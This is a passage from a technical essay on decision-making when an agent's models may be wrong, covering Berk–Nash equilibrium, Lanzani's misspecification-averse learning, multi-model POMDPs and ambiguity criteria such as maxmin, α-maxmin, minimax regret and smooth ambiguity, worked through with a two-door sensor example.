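A right signal multiplies the odds of 0.85 against 0.95 by 0.85/0.95, or 0.89, and a wrong signal multiplies them by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Since 35 per cent of the signals are wrong, the log odds rise by an average of 0.65 ln 0.89 + 0.35 ln 3 = 0.312 per signal. After 20 signals, which take only a few rounds to collect, the expected log odds are 6.24, equivalent to odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of 0.85.

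The quantity that decides this contest is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $p$ is the true distribution of an observation $o$ and $q$ is a model's distribution, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_o p(o)\,\ln\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

The divergence measures the model's average loss in log-likelihood per observation compared with the truth. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and infinite if the model rules out something that can happen. The divergence from the true sensor is 0.122 for the model with accuracy 0.85 and 0.434 for the one with accuracy 0.95. The difference is the 0.312 above.

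Berk (1966) showed that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short argument for the case of two models. After $t$ observations, the odds of one model against the other equal the prior odds times $e^{tG}$, where $G$ is the average difference in log-likelihood per observation. By the law of large numbers, $G$ approaches the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth. If that difference isn't zero, the odds grow or shrink exponentially, and the prior odds contribute only a constant factor.

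If two models are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of an agent who thinks a fair coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4. Each head triples the odds in favor of 3/4 and each tail divides them by three, so the log odds follow a random walk with no drift. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about ten, which gives odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, for one of the two wrong models, and later the agent will become just as sure of the other one.

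The two-door agent settles on an accuracy of 0.85. It then waits for a lead of three in every round, a policy that loses an average of 12.15 a round when the accuracy is really 0.65, as shown in the last section. Learning has helped a little, because the best policy for an accuracy of 0.95 is to open at a lead of two, which would lose about 18.4 a round. But more data will not help. After 100 rounds the agent will have lost about 1,200 when it expected to gain about 500, and under either of its two models the only explanation is extraordinary bad luck.

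The model closest to the truth can lead to a worse action than a more distant one. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent who can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one pays −1, and staying out pays 0. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent's two models give 0.9 and 0.4. Their divergences from the truth are 0.311 and 0.081, so the agent comes to believe the second model and bets on tails, for an average of −0.2. If it had believed the first, it would have bet on heads and averaged 0.2. Divergence measures how well a model predicts, but the best action here depends only on whether heads is more likely than tails.

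### When the policy produces the data

The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent does. In most decision problems, however, the agent's actions affect what it observes, so the best-fitting model depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the model it believes.

Esponda and Pouzo define an equilibrium for this situation, called a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In the simplest version, the agent repeats the same one-step decision. A policy is an equilibrium if it is optimal for some belief that puts all its weight on the agent's models with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the actions the policy takes. When several players all have correct models that can be distinguished using the data, a Berk–Nash equilibrium reduces to an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

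The version for Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state, also has to account for how often the policy visits each state. Let $T$ be the true transition probabilities, $T_\theta$ those of model $\theta$, and $w(s,a)$ the long-run share of time that the agent spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The weighted divergence is

$$K(\theta) = \sum_{s,a} w(s,a)\; D\big(T(s,a,\cdot)\,\|\,T_\theta(s,a,\cdot)\big)$$

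A policy and a set of shares $w$ form an equilibrium if the shares are stationary when the agent follows the policy in the true environment, and if some belief over the models puts all its weight on those that minimise $K$ and makes the policy optimal for the transition probabilities averaged over that belief. Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states and actions, the models vary continuously over a compact set of parameters, and every model has others arbitrarily close to it that give positive probability to everything that can actually happen.

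One of their examples is a monopolist who charges a low or a high price in each period and either sells one unit or sells nothing. A sale makes another sale in the next period more likely, but the monopolist believes that only the current price matters. For illustration, let the two prices be 2 and 3, with these probabilities of a sale:

| | Price 2 | Price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| After a sale | 0.9 | 0.8 |
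| After no sale | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose the monopolist charges 2 in nearly every period. It sells 80 per cent of the time, so most periods follow a sale. When it occasionally charges 3, it sells 68 per cent of the time. Expected revenue appears to be 1.60 at the low price and 2.04 at the high one, so the monopolist switches to the high price. Once it charges 3 in nearly every period, it sells only half the time. Fewer periods now follow a sale, so when it occasionally charges 2, it sells only 65 per cent of the time. Expected revenue appears to be 1.50 at the high price and 1.30 at the low one, so the monopolist has no reason to switch back.

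The high price is therefore an equilibrium. It is optimal given the monopolist's belief, and that belief best fits the data the high price produces. Yet always charging 2 would earn 1.60 a period, and charging 2 after a missed sale and 3 after a sale would earn 1.87. With other numbers, the same mistake can make the price too low, because the monopolist does not notice that a high price does relatively well just after a sale.

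Sometimes no single action is stable. In another example from Esponda and Pouzo, a monopolist can charge 2, which actually earns 68, or 10, which earns 20. It fits a straight demand line, but its limits on the slope and intercept exclude the true line. If it always charges 2, the best-fitting line implies that 10 would earn more, and if it always charges 10, the best-fitting lines imply that 2 would. In the only equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, and believes that both earn about 66.7.

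A wrong model can also be harmless. Under a progressive tax, each extra unit of income is taxed more than the average unit. A taxpayer whose model makes tax a fixed fraction of income will fit the average rate, which is lower than the marginal rate, and so will work too hard. If the model also allows a constant term, and shocks to income are normally distributed, the fitted slope equals the expected marginal rate at the taxpayer's own level of effort. The taxpayer then chooses the right effort despite being wrong about the tax schedule as a whole, because the choice depends only on that marginal rate.

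Esponda and Pouzo prove that, in the repeated one-step problem, if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The same result holds in Markov decision processes for sufficiently impatient agents. For patient agents, the result also requires that, once behaviour has settled, the agent thinks it has nothing left to learn. Otherwise, an action that looks best under a fixed belief may look worse to an agent that expects its belief to change.

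In the repeated two-door game, waiting for a lead of three is an equilibrium for the agent that considers accuracies of 0.85 and 0.95. Walking away is not an equilibrium, because listening is optimal under both models.

Having the true model in the set is not always enough either, because the weighted divergence does not restrict beliefs about actions the agent never takes. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.85 and the agent puts equal probability on 0.85 and 0.65. As the first section showed, listening is then worth about −0.2, so an agent that considers only the current round walks away. Walking away produces no signals, so the odds stay even and the agent walks away from every later round too, giving up 5.16 each time. A more patient agent would accept an expected loss at first to get some signals and find out which sensor it has. Patience would not help the agent that considers only 0.85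 and 0.95, because it already has the data and lacks a model that could explain them.

### Letting bad predictions make the agent cautious

Another fault, Lanzani argues, is that these agents never doubt their set of models. In his coin example, the agent's long-run average payoff is −0.2, although staying out would guarantee 0. He proposes an agent that uses Bayes' rule to weigh its models against each other but becomes more cautious if even the best of them predicts badly.

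For each model $q$, the agent adds an action's expected payoff under a distribution $p$ to a penalty, $D(p\,\|\,q)/\lambda$, for departing from the model. It values the action at the lowest such sum over all $p$, then averages these values across models, weighted by its posterior. The parameter $\lambda$ measures the agent's concern about misspecification. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian. When $\lambda$ is very large, it cares mainly about the worst outcome possible under its models.

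Lanzani makes $\lambda$ depend on the data. After $t$ observations,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\mathrm{LLR}_t}{c\,t}$$

where $\mathrm{LLR}_t$ is the log-likelihood of the best distribution in a much larger, unstructured set, minus that of the best model the agent has. The constant $c$ sets how much unexplained data the agent tolerates. If one of the models is right, $\lambda_t$ goes to zero. Otherwise it approaches the smallest divergence divided by $c$.

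In the coin example the smallest divergence is 0.081, for the model that gives heads a probability of 0.4. Under that model, the cautious value of betting on tails is negative once $\lambda$ exceeds ln 1.5, or 0.405. Dividing 0.081 by 0.405 gives 0.2, so an agent with $c$ below 0.2 eventually stays out and an agent with a larger $c$ keeps betting on tails. (It doesn't discover that it should bet on heads. Caution can stop the losses, but it cannot supply the missing model.)

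Lanzani judges rules for setting $\lambda$ by two properties, safety and consistency. A rule is safe if the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee against every outcome, up to a small margin. A rule is consistent if the agent does nearly as well as possible whenever one of its models is nearly right. The ordinary Bayesian is not safe in the coin example. An agent that always prepares for the worst case is not consistent, because it stays cautious even when its model is nearly right.

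Lanzani proves that the rule above has both properties for some value of $c$ if the same model fits best whatever the agent does, and if any model that nearly matches the best one for one action also nearly matches it for the others. He also shows that in some problems, every rule whose concern grows much faster or much more slowly than $\mathrm{LLR}_t/t$ lacks at least one of these properties. But the right $c$ depends on the problem, and an agent with no idea of the truth cannot work out from the theorem which value to use.

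The speed of the rule also determines where a misspecified agent can end up if its behaviour converges. If its concern responds too slowly, the agent reaches a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no concern at all. An agent whose concern responds too quickly settles on the action with the best worst case over all distributions that its models do not rule out. Lanzani compares the fast-responding agent to people who expect small samples to match the true frequencies closely and so treat ordinary chance variation as evidence against their model. With the recommended rule, the agent reaches a moderate level of caution, set by how badly its best model predicts the results of its own action.

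With that rule, behaviour need not converge. Suppose that in each round the two-door agent either waits for a lead of three or walks away. Listening produces data that neither model explains well, so concern rises until the agent walks away. Rounds in which it walks away contain no signals and therefore nothing unexplained, so its average concern falls and it eventually listens again. The cautious value of listening, computed with accuracy 0.85, reaches zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.033, and a round of listening adds about 0.89 to the log-likelihood ratio. With $c = 1$, the agent therefore ends up listening in about one round in 27, and its average loss falls from 12.15 a round to about 0.45. A smaller $c$ would reduce the loss further. (Lanzani's theorems assume bounded payoffs, which these rounds do not have because the agent may listen for a long time, so this only illustrates the mechanism.)

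Lanzani uses the same mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy. His central bank understands the effects of a conservative policy well but does not realise that an aggressive policy makes inflation more variable. After a period of conservative policy, the bank regains confidence in its model and becomes aggressive. The surprises that follow make it conservative again. If $c$ is small enough, neither policy is stable, but the share of time the bank spends on each can be stable.

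Caution can reduce the effect of the original mistake or make it worse. It reduces the excess effort of the taxpayer who confuses average and marginal rates. But Lanzani also describes a buyer who fails to realise that sellers with better goods ask for more, and therefore bids too little. The buyer sees data they cannot explain and becomes more cautious. Because only a bid of zero has a certain payoff, caution can push the buyer further out of the market.

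The theory also covers a narrower class of problems than POMDPs. The effect of an action depends only on that action, with no state carried from one period to the next, and the agent considers only its current payoff. Lanzani explains in an earlier version of the paper that this avoids the problem of dynamic consistency, where a plan that looks best at the start may not look best later.

### Learned weights over several POMDPs

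Li and Denton, in *Multi-model Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, are much more optimistic about plain Bayesian learning. They consider a decision maker with several published POMDPs for the same problem, with the same states, actions and observations but different probabilities. The decision maker puts an initial weight on each model, updates the weights as in the enlarged-state construction from the first section, and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average value.

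Their small test problem has two models, each with two states, two actions and two observations. They simulate 10,000 cases, half from each model, for each of nine initial beliefs. The policy with learned weights achieves 1.2 to 4.0 per cent less value than a decision maker who knows the true model in each case. The loss is 3.8 to 10.1 per cent for a policy computed from the average of the two models' parameters, and 3.0 to 16.1 per cent for the policy for one model alone.

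The ranking was certain in advance because half of the test cases come from each of the two models, the learned weights start at one half each, and the policy maximises exactly the average that the test measures. The sizes of the gaps are more informative, ranging from very small to more than 13 percentage points.

Their main application is the monitoring of men with low-risk prostate cancer. Each year a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy, which is painful and can miss a cancer that has become more dangerous. The doctor also sees the result of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). Li and Denton have a model from each of four study groups: Johns Hopkins, the University of California in San Francisco (UCSF), the University of Toronto and an international project called PRIAS. They start with equal weights and take each model in turn as the truth. The table gives the extra cost,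 compared with the best policy for the true model, where cost combines the number of biopsies and the delay in finding dangerous cancer:

| True model | Best policy from another group | Worst policy from another group | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 6.5% | 40.4% | 4.8% |
| UCSF | 5.4% | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Toronto | 2.4% | 17.5% | 1.7% |
| PRIAS | 4.2% | 24.7% | 2.0% |

Here the learned weights do better than any policy borrowed from another group, which is useful for a clinic that does not know which group its patients resemble. Li and Denton also argue that maxmin, which chooses the policy whose worst expected value over the models is highest, is too conservative and does worse on average. The second claim is true by definition if the average uses their weights, because their policy maximises that average. But none of their experiments includes a maxmin policy, so they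 do not show how much worst-case protection their policy gives up.

More importantly, the true model is always among those the decision maker considers. Li and Denton say only that, when none of the models is right, Bayes' rule still gives more weight to models that are more likely to have generated the data. The two-door agent weights its models this way, and it loses 12.15 a round.

Their optimism is justified if the set contains a model close to the truth, or at least if the best-fitting model leads to a good policy. Lanzani's warning matters most when all the models are wrong in the same direction about something the decision depends on (for example, when both accuracies are higher than the sensor's true accuracy) and the agent gives up a safe option by trusting them.

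A direct test would leave out each group's model in turn and learn weights over the other three. The published figures give some idea of what might happen if the Johns Hopkins model were left out for low-risk patients who follow it. Using the probabilities that Li and Denton list for three ranges of PSA, the divergence per blood test is 0.023 for the Toronto model, 0.155 for PRIAS and 0.317 for UCSF. Toronto fits best by a wide margin, so the weights would move towards it, even though its policy is the worst of the three for these patients and raises their loss by 40.4 per cent. With one test a year the weights would move slowly, reaching odds of only about 4 to 1 for Toronto over PRIAS after ten tests from an even start, so the actual increase in loss might be much smaller.

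## Writing down an incomplete belief and choosing a criterion

An agent that cannot settle on one model needs a record of the models that remain possible and a criterion, which is a rule for ranking policies using that record. The record does not determine the criterion, so two engineers may agree that a sensor's accuracy is between 0.65 and 0.85 but disagree about whether to rely on it, because one gives more weight to the worst case.

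### Lists and ranges of models

The simplest way to record an incomplete belief is a finite list of possible models, such as the two sensors in the two-door example. An analyst can take the list from published models, as Li and Denton did with their four groups of cancer patients, or ask several experts for one model each. But a list leaves out any models between its members and does not show whether some members are more credible than others.

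With direct test data, the analyst can instead keep every model that fits well enough. Suppose 150 of 200 trial signals from a sensor were correct. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 0.69 to 0.81. Waiting for a lead of three is worth 3.46 at an accuracy of 0.80 and −4.43 at 0.70, so these data do not settle the decision.

When the unknown is a whole table of probabilities, a separate interval for each entry admits models in which every entry is at its least favourable limit at once, which is much less likely than one entry being there. To avoid this, the analyst can keep every distribution $q$ whose Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(\hat p\,\|\,q)$ from the observed frequencies $\hat p$ stays below a limit. For the 200 signals, a limit of 1.92/200, or 0.0096, again gives accuracies from 0.69 to 0.81. For a full table, a divergence limit constrains the entries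 jointly, so a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the others.

Any such region has a sharp boundary, even though models just inside and just outside it fit the data almost equally well. It also accounts only for sampling error, so if the trials took place in good light and the agent works in the dark, the true accuracy may be far outside the interval.

### Credal sets

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, so if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. An even mixture of the two sensor models describes a sensor that has accuracy 0.85 throughout or 0.65 throughout, with equal probability. This is different from a sensor of accuracy 0.75. Waiting for a lead of three is worth (5.16 − 12.15)/2, or about −3.50, under the mixture, but 0.50 with the 0.75 sensor.

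An agent that cares only about the worst case can add mixtures of its models to the set it considers without changing its decision. A policy's expected value is linear in the distribution, so one of the original models always gives the lowest value. *Robust Asset-Liability Management* (2023) uses this argument to extend a set of possible shocks to all probability distributions over them. For other purposes, the mixtures can matter. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2021) that a mixture of two scientific models is less well motivated than either model.

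A credal set can record how probabilities vary together. Suppose two experts estimate the probabilities that a shop's next customer will buy a low-, medium- or high-priced television. One gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The credal set contains these two distributions and every mixture of them. A medium price is at least as likely as a low one in all of these distributions, so a bet that gains 10 on a medium price and loses 10 on a low one has an expected value of at least 0.

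If the agent recorded only the lowest probability of each event, it would also have to allow the distribution 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, under which the bet loses 1 on average. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) makes the general point that a set of distributions can hold more information than the lowest probability it gives each event. But the set doesn't record how credible each distribution is, so it stays the same even if the shop trusts one expert far more than the other.

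### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Some evidence comes with probabilities but does not identify a single outcome. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions for such evidence in the 1960s and 1970s. A belief function is not the same as a belief state. *Decision Making with Belief Functions* (Jaffray and Wakker, 1994) gives the example of a television retailer who must decide at closing time whether to serve a last customer and miss a concert. He knows that 60 per cent of customers own a low-priced set, 30 per cent a medium-priced one and 10 per cent a high-priced one. He also knows that people buy either in the same price range as before or in the next one up, but he does not know how often they move up.

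A mass function $m$ spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of outcomes. Here an owner of a low-priced set may buy low or medium, so the set {low, medium} gets a mass of 0.6. Likewise {medium, high} gets 0.3 and {high} gets 0.1. The belief in an event $A$ is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B), \qquad \mathrm{Pl}(A)=\sum_{B\cap A\neq\emptyset}m(B)$$

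| The customer buys | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.9 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Low or medium | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Low or high | 0.1 | 1 |
| Medium or high | 0.4 | 1 |

Only owners of high-priced sets are certain to buy high, which gives a belief of 0.1. Owners of medium-priced sets might also buy high, which raises the plausibility to 0.4.

Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, explains how to turn a mass function into a credal set, which contains every probability distribution obtained by dividing the mass on each set of outcomes among the members of that set. An event's belief and plausibility are its lowest and highest probabilities over the credal set.

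This structure makes worst cases easy to compute. Suppose the retailer earns 10, 20 or 50 on the three price ranges. To find his worst-case expected profit, he takes the lowest profit in each set and weights it by the set's mass, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 17. Using the highest profits gives a best case of 32. If the concert is worth 25 to him, the evidence does not determine whether he should stay.

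Mass functions are a natural way to represent surveys with coarse answers and databases with missing entries. But a mass function represents complete ignorance within each set. If the retailer suspects that most people stay in the same price range, he must either put a number on that suspicion or leave it out. Belief functions are also less flexible than credal sets. For example, the belief function with the same lowest probabilities as the two experts' set allows the distribution 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so it loses the link between low and medium prices.

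Jaffray and Wakker show that decisions based on belief functions conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that an outcome shared by two options not affect the choice between them. They keep the principle only for outcomes shared in events with known probabilities.

### The worst case

Three policies for the two doors show how the criteria differ. The first is to wait for a lead of three, and the second is to walk away at once. The third, which is more cautious than the first, is to open a door only if the first three signals agree and to walk away at the first disagreement. With the better sensor, this three-in-a-row policy opens the right door 61 per cent of the time and almost never opens the wrong one. With the weaker sensor, it opens the right door only 27 per cent of the time and the wrong one 4 per cent of the time.

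| Policy | Value at 0.85 | Value at 0.65 | Regret at 0.85 | Regret at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lead of three | 5.16 | −12.15 | 0 | 12.15 |
| Three in a row | 3.06 | −4.09 | 2.10 | 4.09 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 5.16 | 0 |

Maxmin ranks a policy $\pi$ by its lowest value over the ambiguity set $\mathcal M$:

$$\min_{m\in\mathcal M} V^\pi_m$$

Either way of listening can lose money, so a maxmin agent walks away.

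Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) motivate the criterion with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the urn with known contents, whether they are betting on black or on red. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn explains both preferences, because if it is below one half, the probability of drawing red is above one half.

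Most of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are standard, such as that the agent can rank any two options and that its rankings are transitive. Their result depends mainly on two others. Certainty independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. In Ellsberg's example, an agent can hedge by taking half a bet on black and half a bet on red, since one of them always wins. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts as if it had a credal set and used maxmin, and that its preferences determine this set uniquely.

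The main objection to maxmin is that the decision depends only on the worst-case model. The agent would still walk away if the better sensor had an accuracy of 0.99, or if only a rumour suggested that the accuracy might be 0.65. When the ambiguity set is a confidence region, the decision depends on where the analyst happened to draw the boundary.

### Weighing the worst against the best

Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to weigh the worst case against the best. With expected values in place of single outcomes, his idea becomes α-maxmin, which ranks a policy by

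$$\alpha \min_{m\in\mathcal M} V^\pi_m + (1-\alpha)\max_{m\in\mathcal M} V^\pi_m$$

At α = 1 the criterion is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent considers only the best case. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out that the criterion has a practical advantage because the agent needs only the ambiguity set, with no prior or penalty over its members. The dynamic form of the criterion, used for repeated decisions, raises further problems.

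In the two-door example, waiting for a lead of three is worth 5.16 − 17.31α, and the three-in-a-row policy is worth 3.06 − 7.15α. The agent therefore waits for a lead of three if α is below about 0.21, uses the three-in-a-row policy if α is between about 0.21 and 0.43, and walks away if α is higher. The retailer, whose profit lies between 17 and 32, should serve the customer if α is below 0.47.

One argument for this criterion comes from Arrow and Hurwicz, who studied an agent with no information about which state holds. Denœux summarises their four axioms. Removing options that the agent would not have chosen should not change its choice. Relabelling options and states should not matter, and neither should deleting a state that duplicates another. If one option does at least as well as another in every state and better in some, the agent should not choose the worse option while rejecting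 the better one. Under some regularity conditions, a rule that meets all four axioms depends only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

A Bayesian who gives every model equal probability violates the axiom about duplicates. With even odds on the two sensors, the three-in-a-row policy is worth about −0.5, so the agent walks away. Suppose the better sensor comes in red and blue versions that work identically. Equal probabilities for the three sensors give the better type a weight of two thirds and make the same policy worth about 0.7, so the color distinction alone changes the agent's decision. A Bayesian with data on how common each sensor is would not have this problem.

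*Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) derives α-maxmin from a more modest starting point. The agent ranks one option above another only if both its worst and its best expected values are at least as high, and otherwise does not compare them. No two of the three two-door policies can be compared this way, because the one with the better best case always has the worse worst case. If the agent must choose anyway, and its complete ranking satisfies some standard conditions, it acts as an α-maxmin agent with one fixed α.

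For these three policies, α-maxmin is the same as a Bayesian calculation with probability 1 − α on the better sensor, because each listening policy does worst with the weaker sensor and α therefore always multiplies the value under that model. The equivalence no longer holds once the agent can also gain from having the weaker sensor. Suppose the agent can take one of two tickets, one that pays 10 if the sensor is the better one and another that pays 10 if it is the weaker one. At α = 0.7 the agent values each ticket at 3 and would rather have a sure payment of 4. A Bayesian's values for the two tickets add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and a Bayesian would prefer that ticket to the sure payment. No prior reproduces the α-maxmin agent's choice, which follows the same pattern as choices in Ellsberg's urn problems.

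At α = 0.3 the agent values either ticket at 7, which is more than the sure 5 it would get from half of each. This violates uncertainty aversion, since the agent refuses to hedge between two tickets it values equally. Another objection, which applies at every α, is that models between the extremes have no effect on the ranking. A policy that does well only at an accuracy of 0.85 therefore ranks the same as one that does well everywhere above 0.66, if their best and worst values are equal.

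### Minimising the largest regret

A minimax-regret agent looks at how much it could have gained with the right model. It chooses the policy that minimises

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\big[V^*_m - V^\pi_m\big]$$

where $V^*_m$ is the value of the best policy for model $m$. In the two-door example the largest regrets are 12.15 for waiting for a lead of three, 4.09 for three in a row and 5.16 for walking away, so the agent uses the three-in-a-row policy. Unlike maxmin, this criterion counts a missed opportunity as a loss, and the missed 5.16 is what makes walking away unattractive.

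The agent can do better by randomising. If it uses the three-in-a-row policy with probability 0.72 and otherwise walks away, its expected regret is about 2.95 with either sensor. Randomising helps only if the agent averages over the coin toss before taking the maximum over sensors. If it takes the worst sensor separately for each result of the toss, its regret is 4.09 or 5.16, an average of about 4.39, so randomising makes things worse. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) draws a related distinction between randomising before and after the state is determined. The usual axiom of uncertainty aversion concerns randomising afterwards, and the paper proposes a model in which people dislike randomising beforehand.

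Minimax regret satisfies three of the Arrow–Hurwicz axioms but violates the one about options the agent would not have chosen. Denœux gives an example with investments whose payoffs depend on three economic scenarios:

| Investment | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37 | 25 | 23 |
| B | 49 | 70 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 96 | 1 |
| D | 22 | 76 | 25 |

The largest regret is 26 for B and 27 for D, so the agent chooses B. If the agent is also offered an investment that pays 100 in the second scenario and nothing in the others, the new investment's largest regret is 49, so the agent does not choose it. But its addition raises the largest regret of B to 30 and leaves that of D at 27, so the agent switches from B to D.

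How serious this is depends on the application. If the benchmark is the best policy for the true model, adding another candidate policy to the comparison does not change the benchmark, but giving the agent a new action can.

### When the agent can weight the models

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. The agent gives each model a probability $\mu(m)$ and ranks policies by

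$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\mu(m)\,\phi\big(V^\pi_m\big)$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function. If $\phi$ is linear, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If $\phi$ is concave, it dislikes policies whose expected value varies from model to model. The underlying assumption is that people can obey expected-utility theory when they weigh outcomes within a model, and again when they weigh models, but with a different attitude to the two kinds of uncertainty. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) describes the result as a separation of three things: the utility of outcomes, the attitude to ambiguity and the belief over models.

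A common choice is $\phi(x)=-e^{-\gamma x}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means more aversion. Suppose the two-door agent gives the better sensor a probability of 0.9. Of the three policies, it then chooses waiting for a lead of three if $\gamma$ is below about 0.07, the three-in-a-row policy if $\gamma$ is between about 0.07 and about 0.51, and walking away if $\gamma$ is larger.

Bäuerle and Rieder (2019), in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*, analyse this choice for decision processes with visible states and an unknown parameter. For small $\gamma$, the agent approximately maximises the average of $V^\pi_m$ over models minus $\gamma/2$ times the variance over models. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the agent considers only the worst case. They show that for values of $\gamma$ in between, the agent's best policy is also the best policy for an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic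 prior. In the two-door example with $\gamma=0.2$, the agent uses the three-in-a-row policy, as would a Bayesian who gave the better sensor a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.9.

That pessimistic prior depends on the rewards as well as on the evidence, so the agent cannot reuse it in another problem. The larger objection to the smooth model is that it requires a prior $\mu$ over models. Without good grounds for choosing $\mu$, the smooth model is as arbitrary as the Bayesian reply.

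### When every model may be wrong

The criteria above all assume that the truth is in the set, or at least do nothing to prepare for its being outside. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences for an agent that has one reference model $q$ but doubts it. The agent values a policy by the same penalised worst case that Lanzani's agent computes for each of its models. With $u$ for the total reward, this value is

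$$\min_p\Big\{\mathbb E_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb E_q\big[e^{-\lambda u}\big]$$

Here $p$ can be any distribution over outcomes, and a larger $\lambda$ again means more doubt. (Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the reciprocal.)

With accuracy 0.85 as the reference model and $\lambda=0.01$, waiting for a lead of three is worth 4.65 and the three-in-a-row policy is worth 2.68. Both values fall to roughly zero as $\lambda$ rises to about 0.033, and beyond that the agent prefers walking away to either policy. It never uses the three-in-a-row policy, although that policy suits an agent unsure which sensor it has. The doubt here is about outcomes, the most important being the loss of 100 from opening the wrong door, and both policies open a door on the same evidence, a lead of three. The agent would do better to demand more evidence,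 since waiting for a lead of four is still worth about 3.1 at $\lambda=0.033$.

The main weakness is that the right-hand side of the formula ranks policies in the same order as the expected value of $-e^{-\lambda u}$ under $q$. An agent that doubts its model therefore makes the same choices as one that fully trusts the model but is more averse to risk, and their behaviour does not reveal which is which. For the same reason, the doubting agent obeys the sure-thing principle, so to produce Ellsberg's pattern it must exempt some probabilities from its doubts, such as those of the urn with known contents.

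Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues extend the idea to an agent with a set $Q$ of "structured" models, which have some scientific motivation, all of which may be wrong. The agent values a policy at

$$\min_p\Big\{\mathbb E_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\min_{q\in Q}D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

The penalty now grows with the distance from the nearest structured model. This value equals the lowest result from applying the multiplier formula to each model in $Q$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the agent becomes a maxmin agent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a maxmin agent as neutral towards misspecification, meaning that it guards against choosing the wrong model from its set but not against the set itself being wrong.

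Suppose that the two candidate accuracies are 0.85 and 0.80. A maxmin agent waits for a lead of three, which guarantees 3.46. With $\lambda=0.01$, the misspecification-averse value of that policy is 2.08, while waiting for a lead of four is worth 2.55. Doubt about the whole set makes the agent ask for one more signal. (If the set contains 0.65, the maxmin agent already prefers walking away to either way of listening, and the extra doubt changes nothing.)

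The axioms describe an agent's two rankings of its options. The first contains only the comparisons that the agent can justify with every structured model, so it may be incomplete. The second governs the agent's choices and must be complete. It must agree with the first wherever the first ranks two options. Where the first doesn't rank a sure payoff against an uncertain option, the agent must prefer the sure payoff. Further axioms relate the rankings to $Q$. For example, if every structured model implies that two options will give the same result, the agent must be indifferent between them.

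*Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives maxmin from two rankings of the agent's options. In the ranking the agent can justify, one option is placed above another only when all the priors agree. Statisticians and engineers get similar formulas from distributionally robust optimisation, which protects a decision against errors in an estimated distribution. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) connects that work to maxmin and to the general class of worst-case criteria with a penalty.

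In practice, the agent still needs a value for $\lambda$, which the axioms do not determine. Lanzani's rule sets it from the data, but only for repeated decisions. The criterion also adds caution in two steps, first by taking the worst model and then by taking a worse distribution near it. An agent with a broad set $Q$ may therefore guard twice against the same possible error.

### Separating caution from ignorance

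An engineer who wants an agent to share a client's attitude to ambiguity might try to measure that attitude. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 154 subjects each made 50 investment choices. Each asset paid off in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the subjects knew only that the other two had a combined probability of two thirds.

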